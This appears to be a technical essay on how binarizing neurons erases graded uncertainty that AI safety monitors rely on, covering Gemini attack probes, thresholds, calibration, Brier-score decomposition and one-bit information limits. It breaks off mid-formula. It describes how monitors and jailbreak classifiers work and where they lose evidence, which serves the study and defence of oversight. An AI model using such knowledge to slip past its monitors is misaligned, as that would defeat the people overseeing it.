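# Does forcing neurons to be fully on or off erase the graded uncertainty that overseers need?

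## On/off neurons, graded evidence and what an overseer does with them

An artificial neural network is made of many small calculating units called neurons, each of which turns a list of input numbers into one output number. Some outputs track properties that people care about, such as whether a request to a chatbot is dangerous. A *detector* is a neuron, a feature (a pattern in the network's internal values) or a small classifier that people read as a sign that such a property is present. Google DeepMind uses detectors on its language model Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They collect the internal values that Gemini computes while it processes a request, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate attacks from harmless requests using those values.

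The simplest probe does the same arithmetic as a single neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get the *pre-activation*, which an *activation function* then converts into the output. One common activation function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 gives a pre-activation of 0.2, and a request for working malware gives 6, the sigmoid outputs 0.55 and 0.998. A step function, which outputs 1 for any positive sum and 0 otherwise, would output 1 for both.

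A sigmoid can come close to this by itself. Its output rises only from 0.9975 to 0.9991 as the pre-activation goes from 6 to 7. This is *saturation*, where a neuron's output is near one end of its range and hardly changes with its input. *Binarization* goes further and replaces the graded value with one of two values, usually by applying a threshold. A program with enough precision could invert the sigmoid to tell a 6 from a 7, but it couldn't do so after both outputs had been binarized to 1.

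An *overseer* is a person or program that watches a model and decides what to trust, check or stop. An overseer who sees only the 1 cannot tell that the Equifax question was a close call. On/off units still have serious advocates, mainly people who want to understand networks' internal workings.

### Why on/off units attract interpretability researchers

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a network do. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most connection weights are zero, then identified the few components needed for each task in a set of simple Python-writing tasks. They argue that researchers must show that a feature activates if and only if some concept is present, and must also either explain why its activation is stronger in some cases than in others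 or argue that the strength doesn't matter. An on/off unit has only one active level, so there is no variation in strength to explain.

Forcing neurons to be fully on or off can erase graded information. When Gao and colleagues replaced the graded values in their circuits with two-level steps, the circuits could often still do their tasks, but some features depended on more than two levels. One value in a circuit that counts brackets had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list, so any single cutoff merges two of them. Other values grew steadily through a text, which let the model give more weight to recent words.

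*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that many of the graded features found by sparse autoencoders and related tools make sense only when they are strongly active. These tools are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature fired inside code documentation across the top 70% of its range, and in assorted other contexts below that. Researchers tend to judge a feature by its strongest examples, so its exact strength can carry information that nobody has interpreted. Forcing the value to 0 or 1 prevents this, but in the paper's experiments it also produced more features that fire very often and have no recognisable meaning.

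A neuron's weak activations can indicate a different concept from its strong ones, so a weak activation isn't always weak evidence of the same thing. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides the range of single neurons in an image network into eight equal buckets and counts which kinds of picture fall into each. One neuron responded to dogs at low activations and to snow at the highest. Someone who named it from its strongest examples would call it a snow detector, and would then mistake every picture of a dog for weak evidence of snow. This pattern seems to be common. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), about 85% of the neurons examined responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Making the dog-and-snow neuron switch on only high in its range would remove the misleading signal.

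The lower range still has some value. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), the researcher blanked out one band of activations at a time and checked how the predictions changed. The network used all the bands, though the lowest mattered least. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) finds that pictures in the middle of an output neuron's range include many mislabelled and untypical cases, which are the ones a reviewer would want to see. Middle values behave like doubt in an output neuron, probably because training ties it to one class, but they may not in an arbitrary hidden neuron.

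### What overseers do with a graded score

A *graded score* is a detector output that can take many values and so can express strength of evidence. It is usually turned into a yes-or-no decision by setting a threshold. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted count of errors on validation data. A missed attack has a weight of 5, a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack has a weight of 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, because nearly all users are innocent. Someone with other priorities can change the weights and move the threshold without retraining anything. With an on/off unit, whoever trained or converted the network has already set the threshold.

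*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* sets cut-offs differently, starting from the number of alarms that hospital staff can handle. For nausea, raising an alarm on 10% of treatments meant setting the threshold at a predicted risk of 22.9%. Of those alarms, 28.5% preceded a real worsening, compared with 9.2% of treatments overall. Raising alarms at the 10% rate for each of nine symptoms produced too many, so the researchers also tried a common risk threshold of 41%. The share of correct alarms rose for seven symptoms, but there were no longer any alarms for anxiety or nausea. The researchers could not have run this experiment with nine on/off detectors whose thresholds were already built in.

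Thresholds also transfer poorly to new data. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) takes probes trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in general and tests them on harmful and harmless requests about the same topics. On one model, Llama, the unchanged threshold blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. With graded scores, an overseer can notice that the scores have shifted and look for a better threshold, but here the two groups' scores overlapped, so no single threshold would have worked well.

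Ranking requires less of a score than thresholding does, since only the order matters. A team with 500 alarms and time to read 50 can take the top 50 if the alarms have graded scores, but has to pick at random if every alarm is a 1. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A change to a detector can improve ranking without improving thresholding. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), adding a short classification instruction after the user's request improved the ranking of malicious requests, even when the instruction used placeholder class names. Only the real names improved precision at the low false-alarm rates needed in deployment.

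Referral, which sends uncertain cases for a second check, depends more than any other use on the middle of the range. A single on/off output has no intermediate values, so it can't single out those cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the Gemini probe. They treat requests below the lower one as harmless and requests above the upper one as attacks, and send the rest to a full language model, which is slower and far more expensive. Referring about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds the same arrangement into one detector. The detector starts with a plain weighted sum and stops if the resulting probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds terms for pairs of neurons, then for larger groups, until the answer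 is clear or there are no more terms to add.

Overseers also combine signals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Its probes score each token (a word or piece of a word) and average the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single outlier doesn't get a whole text flagged. 0s and 1s can be averaged too, but then a token that barely crossed the threshold counts as much as one far above it.

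A little evidence suggests that graded alerts help human overseers too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving-simulator experiment in which graded alerts led to fewer wrong reactions to needless warnings than all-or-nothing alerts did, and drivers trusted the graded alerts more. The drivers were distracted and the hazard was always a braking car ahead, conditions quite different from those of a reviewer reading flagged chats.

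### Calibration, and why an activation is not yet a probability

Most of these uses work better if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 80% of the requests that a calibrated detector scores at 0.8 are dangerous. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe two systems that need accurate confidence scores. A diagnostic network should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence.

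The standard measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over bins of confidence. For a yes/no detector, *TCE* (2023) writes it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{N_b}{N}\,\left|\hat{P}_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

where B is the number of bins, N the number of cases, N_b the number in bin b, P̂_b the share of those that are truly positive, and s̄_b their average score. Take 100 invented requests in three bins:

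| Score | Requests | Average score | Truly dangerous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 60 | 0.10 | 3 (0.05) | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.50 | 6 (0.30) | 0.20 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 16 (0.80) | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09.

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without giving useful scores. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats. It is perfectly calibrated but useless because it has no *resolution*, meaning its scores don't separate cases with different true probabilities. Binning can also understate the error, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. On the ImageNet pictures, Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, then found with finer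 bins that the true error was at least twice that.

A neuron's activation can be read as a probability only after someone fits a mapping from activation to frequency. This holds even for a sigmoid neuron, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained sigmoid probes on the internal values of four language models to detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct. The probes ranked answers fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.775 on textbook-style questions. Their outputs were poor probabilities, with a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341 over four models and four writing styles. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers a and b on labelled cases and reports σ(az + b) in place of σ(z), reduced the error to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which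 fits a rising step function, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because there were too few cases to fit so flexible a curve. For one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so an on/off threshold fixed in advance would have been badly placed for some styles.

Other probes do much better without any such repair. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.000 and 0.010 for two probes in a small test. A fully trained text classifier got 0.002 to 0.033 on the same data, so the task may be easy. Scores that are nearly always close to 0 or 1, and nearly always right, have little calibration error. Overseers therefore need to measure a detector's calibration on the task at hand.

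The mapping also works for an on/off unit. If the invented detector above switched on at two thirds, "on" would translate to 0.80 and "off" to 9 in 80, or about 0.11. Both figures are accurate, but an overseer could no longer distinguish the 20 doubtful requests, 30% of which were dangerous, from the other "off" cases.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An on/off neuron's own value loses information in the cases of the Equifax question and the malware order. Pre-activations of 0.2 and 6 both become 1, and no later calculation on that value alone can tell them apart.

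Whether the network's final output becomes miscalibrated is a separate question. That output may draw on thousands of units, and a weighted sum of thousands of 0s and 1s can take many values, so a network with on/off units inside can still output 0.55 for one request and 0.998 for another. Graded units don't guarantee good calibration. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers with ordinary graded neurons, a five-layer network of a 1998 design and a modern one with 110 layers. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

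An overseer with access to the internals may or may not lose evidence, depending on which values it receives. A binarized neuron still computes its weighted sum before the step, so a monitor that records the pre-activation still records 0.2 and 6. A monitor that receives only the 0s and 1s can recover the missing evidence only if other units carry it. The possible loss also depends on how much more informative the internals are than the output, which varies. Mishra and colleagues compared their probes with the probability that each model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probes ranked answers better by 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC on the two smaller models and had almost no advantage on the two larger ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes of internal values to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over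 50 attempts, and deliberately keeps this estimate separate from the confidence that the model states in words.

An ECE computed on a binarized network's answers therefore measures only the calibration of its final output. The answers can be well calibrated even when a hidden detector outputs 1 for both the Equifax question and the malware order.

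## What a threshold can and cannot destroy: the theory

The Equifax question and the malware order have pre-activations of 0.2 and 6, and a step function turns both into 1. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, limits what anyone can do with that 1 afterwards. In words, no calculation on a value can add information about the world that the value didn't already carry. For the version in symbols, let Y be the truth about a request (1 if it is dangerous, 0 if not), Z the pre-activation and B the output of the step. The *mutual information* I(Y;Z) is the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Because B depends on the request only through Z,

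$$I(Y;B) \le I(Y;Z)$$

and the same bound holds for anything that a later layer or a monitor computes from B alone. It doesn't cover evidence that reaches the later layer by another route, such as other units or a connection that bypasses the step.

Thresholding loses I(Y;Z) − I(Y;B) = I(Y;Z | B), the information the pre-activation still gives about the truth once we know whether the unit is on. This is zero if the probability of danger is constant within the "on" cases and within the "off" cases. A threshold between two tight clusters of evidence therefore loses nothing, while one through the middle of a continuum usually loses some information.

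### Steep units and hard units

A sigmoid can be steep enough to look like a step function and still be a sigmoid. Suppose a unit multiplies its pre-activation z by a *gain* g before applying the sigmoid, so that it outputs σ(gz). At a gain of 10, the output for the Equifax question is 0.88 instead of 0.55, and the output for the malware order is within 10⁻²⁶ of 1. But the function still rises everywhere, so the ranking of cases, and therefore the AUROC, is the same at every gain. Anyone who knows the gain can still recover z from an output s, using z = ln(s/(1 − s))/g.

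A high gain damages calibration. If 0.55 was an accurate probability for requests like the Equifax question, 0.88 is much too high. Platt scaling can repair this fully by dividing gz by 10. It cannot repair a step, which distorts the probabilities and also removes differences between cases.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if a network has strictly increasing activation functions and no noise, the mutual information between its input and a hidden layer is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite dataset, for practically any weights. This is because the units can hold details of the input in arbitrarily fine variations of their values. Earlier researchers had reported that hidden layers lose information during training, but Goldfeld and colleagues show that the apparent loss came from sorting the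 units' values into bins before measuring.

Computers can't store arbitrarily fine variations, though. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, keeps 8 significant binary digits, according to the explainer *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020). Its largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁸, about 0.996, so a computer that rounds to the nearest number stores any output above 1 − 2⁻⁹, about 0.998, as exactly 1. The sigmoid reaches that level when its input is ln 511, or about 6.24. At a gain of 10, this corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.62, so a request at 0.7 and the malware order at 6 are both stored as 1. The Equifax question is still stored as about 0.88.

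More digits push the limit outwards without removing it:

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Sigmoid input above which the output rounds to 1 | Pre-activation at gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 6.24 | 0.62 |
| fp16 (half precision) | 11 | 8.32 | 0.83 |
| fp32 (single precision) | 24 | 17.3 | 1.73 |
| fp64 (double precision) | 53 | 37.4 | 3.74 |

This also happens in practice. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) mentions activation levels near saturation that are indistinguishable even as 64-bit numbers.

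Rounding merges more outputs near 1 than near 0, because floating-point numbers are packed far more densely near 0. *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018) lists the smallest normal bfloat16 number as 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, so outputs near 0 stay distinct until the sigmoid's input falls to about −87. A detector that computes the probability that a request is *harmless*, as σ(−gz), would give 0.0009 for the request at 0.7 and about 10⁻²⁶ for the malware order. It would keep them apart in the same 16 bits but merge the clearly harmless requests. How much low precision affects the calibration of a whole model has to be measured by experiment.

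Noise merges cases much as rounding does. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single neuron with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its output. The neuron had to output −1 for the inputs −3, −1 and 1, and +1 for the input 3. Its weight grew during training, with a bias of about −2.3 times the weight. At a weight of 1, the inputs −3 and −1 give −0.99995 and −0.997, which differ by less than the noise's standard deviation, while the input 1 gives −0.86 and can still be told apart. At a weight of 3, the input 1 gives −0.999 and has merged with the other two, so the neuron no longer distinguishes the negative case closest to the boundary from the clear negatives. The measured information dipped twice during training, once for each merger.

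Some steepness helps a reader with limited precision. *Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) recounts an experiment in which researchers fed normally distributed inputs to one tanh unit and sorted its outputs into bins of fixed width. The information they measured rose with the unit's weight and then fell, because a very small weight squeezes all the outputs together around 0 and a very large one pushes them toward -1 and 1.

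Networks don't need to saturate to be accurate, at least on a small task. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a network with 12 inputs and tanh units. The units saturated, and the network reached 97% test accuracy. They then trained it with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops the weights from growing. Most units no longer saturated, and the accuracy was 98%.

### Measuring the loss with the Brier score

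The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a score S, read as a probability, and the outcome Y. Lower is better. It depends on resolution as well as calibration, as a short derivation shows. Let C be the true frequency of positives among cases with score S, and split S − Y into (S − C) + (C − Y). Squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C-Y)^2]$$

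with no cross term, because C − Y averages to zero among cases with the same score. Outcomes with frequency C have variance C(1 − C), and the average of C(1 − C) equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Var(C), where ȳ is the overall share of positives. Hence

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(C)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

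The last term squares the gaps between score and frequency, where the ECE takes their absolute size.

In an invented example, 1,000 requests fall into four groups of 250, with true rates of danger of 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95. A graded detector scores each group at its true rate. A threshold at 0.5 merges the two lower groups into one with an average rate of 0.2, and the two upper groups into one with an average rate of 0.8.

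| Reading of the detector | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0 | 0.875 |
| On/off, mapped to 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| On/off, read as 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

ECE is zero for both the graded score and the mapped on/off score, so ECE alone cannot reveal the loss. Accuracy can't either, because all three readings get 800 requests right with a cut at 0.5. The loss does show up in mutual information, where the graded score provides 0.39 of the one bit needed to determine whether a request is dangerous and the on/off score provides 0.28.

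The loss matters in practice when an overseer has time to check only some of the cases. Suppose the overseer can check 500 requests and never makes a mistake. With graded scores, the overseer checks the two middle groups, which leaves about 25 errors in the other groups. With on/off scores, every request has the same 20% chance of error, so the overseer can only pick 500 at random, which leaves about 100 errors.

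The difference between graded and on/off scores also matters if the relative harm of errors changes. If a missed danger is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy with graded scores is to flag everything except the lowest group, which results in total harm equal to 325 false alarms. With on/off scores, the best policy is to flag all 1,000 requests, which results in harm equal to 500 false alarms. If the two errors are equally bad and nobody checks anything, both detectors result in harm equal to 200 false alarms, so the overseer loses nothing by using the on/off unit.

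*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits the same score into calibration loss, *grouping loss* and irreducible loss. The damage from thresholding appears in the grouping loss, which arises when cases with the same score from a classifier have different true probabilities. In the paper's example, a calibrated classifier gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer, but the group could contain a subgroup where everyone has it and another where only 20% do. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among cases with equal scores, averaged over the scores. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) connects this term with resolution, in the sense of how fine-grained a model's scores are.

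Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that sorting scores into bins adds grouping loss equal to the variance of the calibrated scores inside each bin. In the four-group example, the lower bin contains rates of 0.05 and 0.35, each 0.15 away from their average, and the upper bin has the same spread. The variance in each bin is 0.15², or 0.0225, which equals the rise in the Brier score from 0.1375 to 0.16.

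Graded scores can have grouping loss too. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found it in pre-trained image and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data. To estimate it, they divided cases with about the same score into regions by their other features and compared the frequency of positives across regions. For example, cases scored at 0.7 might be positive 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, a difference that the score doesn't show. This method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, since more differences may remain within each region. An overseer could test an on/off detector the same way, by dividing the "on" cases by some other signal and checking whether the frequency of positives differs.

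Thresholding can seem like an improvement if we look only at calibration, because errors can cancel inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues show that, for any choice of bins, a model can have a true calibration error of at least 0.49 while a version that outputs each bin's average score has an error of zero. The binned scores can still have a higher mean squared error. This increase is small if there are many bins, but an on/off unit has only two.

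Recalibration is limited for the same reason. *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation* (Chouragui, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) compares it to cleaning up a signal, where the quality of the signal limits the benefit. In the four-group example, mapping 0 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16, and no other mapping of those two values can lower it further.

### How much evidence one bit keeps

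The invented groups show that a threshold can lose information, but the amount depends on the rates chosen. Engineers have worked out a standard case exactly, because receivers that record only the sign of each measurement are simple to build. Suppose each measurement is an unknown level θ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the receiver records only whether the result exceeds a threshold α. *Fisher information* measures how precisely such data can pin down θ: with Fisher information F per measurement, the best estimate from a large number n of measurements has a variance of about 1/(nF). A full measurement has F = 1. The recorded bit has

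$$F = \frac{\varphi(d)^2}{\Phi(d)\,(1-\Phi(d))}, \qquad d = \theta - \alpha$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable lies below d. *A Lower Bound for the Fisher Information Measure* (2013) gives this in an equivalent form. At d = 0 the formula becomes (1/2π)/(1/4) = 2/π, or about 64%. The sign of a weak signal in Gaussian noise therefore keeps 64% of the Fisher information, and the receiver needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many measurements for the same precision.

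The same factor appears in related problems. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) finds that a one-bit receiver's information tends to 2/π of an ideal receiver's as the signal gets weaker. *Low SNR Asymptotic Rates of Vector Channels with One-Bit Outputs* (2017) finds that one-bit outputs reduce the capacity of noisy communication channels by this factor when the signal is weak. In *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements*, Kipnis and Duchi (2017) prove that choosing the threshold cleverly doesn't help any further when estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Even if the rule for each bit can depend on all the earlier bits, the estimate needs at least π/2 times as many samples in the long run as it would with the full measurements. They also give a method that achieves this bound.

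A badly placed threshold does much worse. These values follow from the formula:

| Distance between level and threshold, in standard deviations of the noise | Fisher information kept | Measurements needed, compared with graded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.57 times |
| 1 | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 13% | 7.6 times |
| 3 | 1.5% | 69 times |

*Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) also puts the efficiency below 0.15 for thresholds two or more standard deviations away. A detector with overwhelming evidence is in the bottom row. It is on nearly every time, so even many readings give little idea of how far above the threshold the evidence lies. *Multiple Parameter Estimation With Quantized Channel Output* (2010) points out that more noise can then improve the estimate, because some readings fall below the threshold and their share depends on the distance.

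These figures describe repeated measurements of one quantity, each with independent noise. They apply fairly directly to a monitor that averages a detector's output over many tokens with independent errors, but a detector that fires once per request gives only one measurement, so there is nothing to average.

Medical statisticians call this problem dichotomisation, which means splitting a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" and "low". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, state that a split at the median reduces a study's power to detect a relationship by as much as throwing away a third of the data would. That is close to the 36% from the Gaussian calculation. They also warn that dichotomising makes patients just either side of the cut look very different when they are very similar.

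Researchers seem to underestimate this loss. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study of 21,435 randomised trials that Erik did with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome, often made by splitting a numerical one. These binary trials had larger samples on average than the others, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The two kinds of trial may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

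A reader's comment under Erik's post gives an example that is closer to an overseer's position because it concerns single patients. Doctors diagnose acute pancreatitis from the level of lipase in the blood, with a cut-off of 300 units. Overall, results above the cut-off are about 9 times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. But a result of 301 is almost equally likely in both groups, so it is very weak evidence, whereas a result of 3,000 is strong evidence. A doctor who sees only "positive" would apply the factor of 9 to either result.

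Splitting a graded measurement into two categories sometimes works better in practice than keeping it graded. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* concerns a scale that psychiatrists use to rate how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data where raters agreed well at one end of the scale and poorly at the other, a standard test on the split scale detected associations more often than a correlation on the full scale did. When the raters were equally reliable throughout, the correlation on the full scale did better. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which compares the best possible uses of each value. A correlation gives differences at the unreliable end the same weight as differences at the reliable end, and a method that took the unreliability into account could do at least as well as the split. But an overseer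 who reads activations naively may make the same mistake of weighting all differences equally, especially with a neuron like the one that responded to dogs at low activations and to snow at high ones.

### Graded quantities in many on/off units

Several on/off units can together carry information that a single unit loses. In the four-group example, three units that receive the same pre-activation, each with its threshold between a different pair of neighbouring groups, would restore the graded score completely. None would be on for the lowest group, one for the next, then two, then three. The three-level bracket counter that Gao and colleagues found would need two such units. N units with different thresholds divide the range into N + 1 intervals. Without noise, the number of active units therefore carries at most log₂(N + 1) bits, as McDonnell, Stocks and Abbott note in *Optimal Stimulus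 and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance* (2007).

The first few extra units help the most. For a weak Gaussian signal, thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations of the noise keep 88% of the Fisher information, compared with 64% for one threshold. Altman and Royston similarly remark that dividing patients into four or five groups can lose quite little information.

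Infinitely many on/off units with staggered thresholds can together approximate one graded unit. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) started from a network with random on/off units and replaced each unit with infinitely many copies that had the same weights but increasingly negative biases, so that a higher pre-activation switches on more copies. They found that a noisy *rectified linear unit*, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, efficiently approximates the number of copies switched on. It learned better features than the on/off units on two image-recognition tasks, and it preserved relative intensities through several layers, which the on/off units did not.

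Units with identical thresholds can also carry a graded quantity if each has its own independent noise. Suppose the noise makes each of 100 units switch on with probability σ(z). The Equifax question, at z = 0.2, switches on 55 of them, give or take 5, and the malware order switches on 99 or 100. The count easily separates these two, but it couldn't reliably separate the Equifax question from a request at z = 0, which switches on 50, give or take 5. Some concept-layer methods use the same principle by averaging many 0-or-1 samples of one concept.

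Noise can substitute for staggered thresholds, but the units then carry less information. For large N, McDonnell and colleagues calculate that identical units with independent noise can carry at most about 0.5 log₂ N − 0.4 bits. A thousand of them can therefore carry at most about 4.6 bits, while a thousand staggered units without noise could carry nearly 10. If the noise is unavoidable, however, staggering may no longer help. In *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding*, McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues searched by computer for the best thresholds for 15 units. Without noise, every threshold was different. As the noise grew, the best thresholds clustered at fewer and fewer values, until all of them were at the signal's mean. For very large arrays, this last change happens when the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.91 times that of the signal.

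Exact copies of one unit add no information. If 100 units have the same threshold and either no noise or shared noise, they are all on or all off, and the count is 0 or 100. Fisher information adds up over units only if their noise is independent. So unless an overseer knows how the units' errors are related, they can't tell whether 100 active units are 100 pieces of evidence or one.

Trained networks fall between these cases. Their units usually have no random noise, but they make different errors because their weights differ. Goldfeld and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and recorded only whether each unit's value was above or below zero. The resulting patterns still identified nearly all of 10,000 images, even though the individual units in one layer had become less varied during training. A pattern can identify an image without showing how doubtful that image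 is. Someone would have to train a decoder on labelled cases to convert the patterns into a strength of evidence, and the theory does not guarantee that the decoder would work on new kinds of input.

### Reading the pre-activation

An overseer with access to the network's internals has a much simpler option, which is to read a binarized unit's weighted sum before the step. The data-processing inequality places no limit on a monitor that does this. If the weighted sum separates the four invented groups, a monitor that records it and maps it to frequencies brings the Brier score back down to 0.1375. The monitor has to record the sum when the network computes it, because nobody can work it out later from the 0 or 1.

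This also helps with steep units at low precision. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so pre-activations of 6 and 7 stay distinct even where both sigmoid outputs round to 1.

Later layers don't use the difference, however. If an engineer changed the Equifax question's sum from 0.2 to 6, nothing after the step would change. An overseer therefore shouldn't take the pre-activation as a measure of how confident the network is in its final answer, though a sum of 0.2 can still be a reason to refer the question for a second check.

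The raw pre-activation also has no fixed scale. Multiplying a binarized unit's weights and bias by 10 turns a pre-activation of 0.2 into 2 without changing the network's behaviour. A pre-activation of 2 in one unit may be weaker evidence than 0.5 in another, so each unit needs its own mapping from pre-activations to frequencies. Good performance on the network's own task is no evidence that the distance from the threshold tracks the probability of danger, because the unit's output depends only on which side of the threshold the pre-activation falls.

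Earlier thresholds also limit the pre-activation. If the unit's inputs are themselves 0s and 1s, its sum can reflect only the information those thresholds kept. Ten on/off inputs with equal weights give a sum with only 11 possible values. If one of those inputs was a 1 for both the Equifax question and the malware order, reading the later sum won't recover the difference between 0.2 and 6.

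## Networks trained to use on/off hidden units

Replacing a trained network's graded units with step functions usually makes it much less accurate, because the later layers learned to work with graded values. In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) binarized every hidden layer of an image classifier, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes, fell from 75.4% to 18%. They then trained a network of the same design in a way that pushed its units towards 0 and 1, and it reached 72%. The rest of a network can adapt to on/off units if it learns alongside them, so the network's answers can still reflect information that a single threshold destroys.

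### How training produces saturation

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the *loss*, a number that measures the network's errors, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers it. This fails for a unit that steps between 0 and 1, because a small change in a weight nearly always leaves the unit's output unchanged. Researchers therefore either start with graded units and drive them towards 0 or 1 during training, or use real steps and calculate the gradient as if they had a slope.

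Noise can drive graded units to their extremes. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, used it in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their hidden units' outputs back in at the next step. The hidden units compute

$$h_t = \tanh\left(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + h_{t-1} \circ X_\nu + b\right)$$

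where x_t is the symbol at step t, h_t the list of the units' outputs, W_x and W_h the weights, and b a list of constants. X_ν contains a fresh random number for each unit, with mean 0 and a spread set by ν, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

A tanh unit gives a steady output under such noise only if its pre-activation z is far from zero. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh² z, so small pre-activation noise with standard deviation s becomes output noise of about s(1 − tanh² z). If s is 0.1, the output noise is 0.1 at z = 0, 0.007 at z = 2 and 0.001 at z = 3. Steadier outputs mean fewer errors, so gradient descent moves the units towards the flat ends of the curve. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also penalise large weights, which pulls unneeded units towards an output of 0. Constant noise would counteract this, so they multiply the noise by the unit's previous output, which means a unit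 at 0 receives none.

Wu and colleagues reward steep slopes instead. Their units compute

$$f(y) = \min(\max(ky + 0.5,\ 0),\ 1)$$

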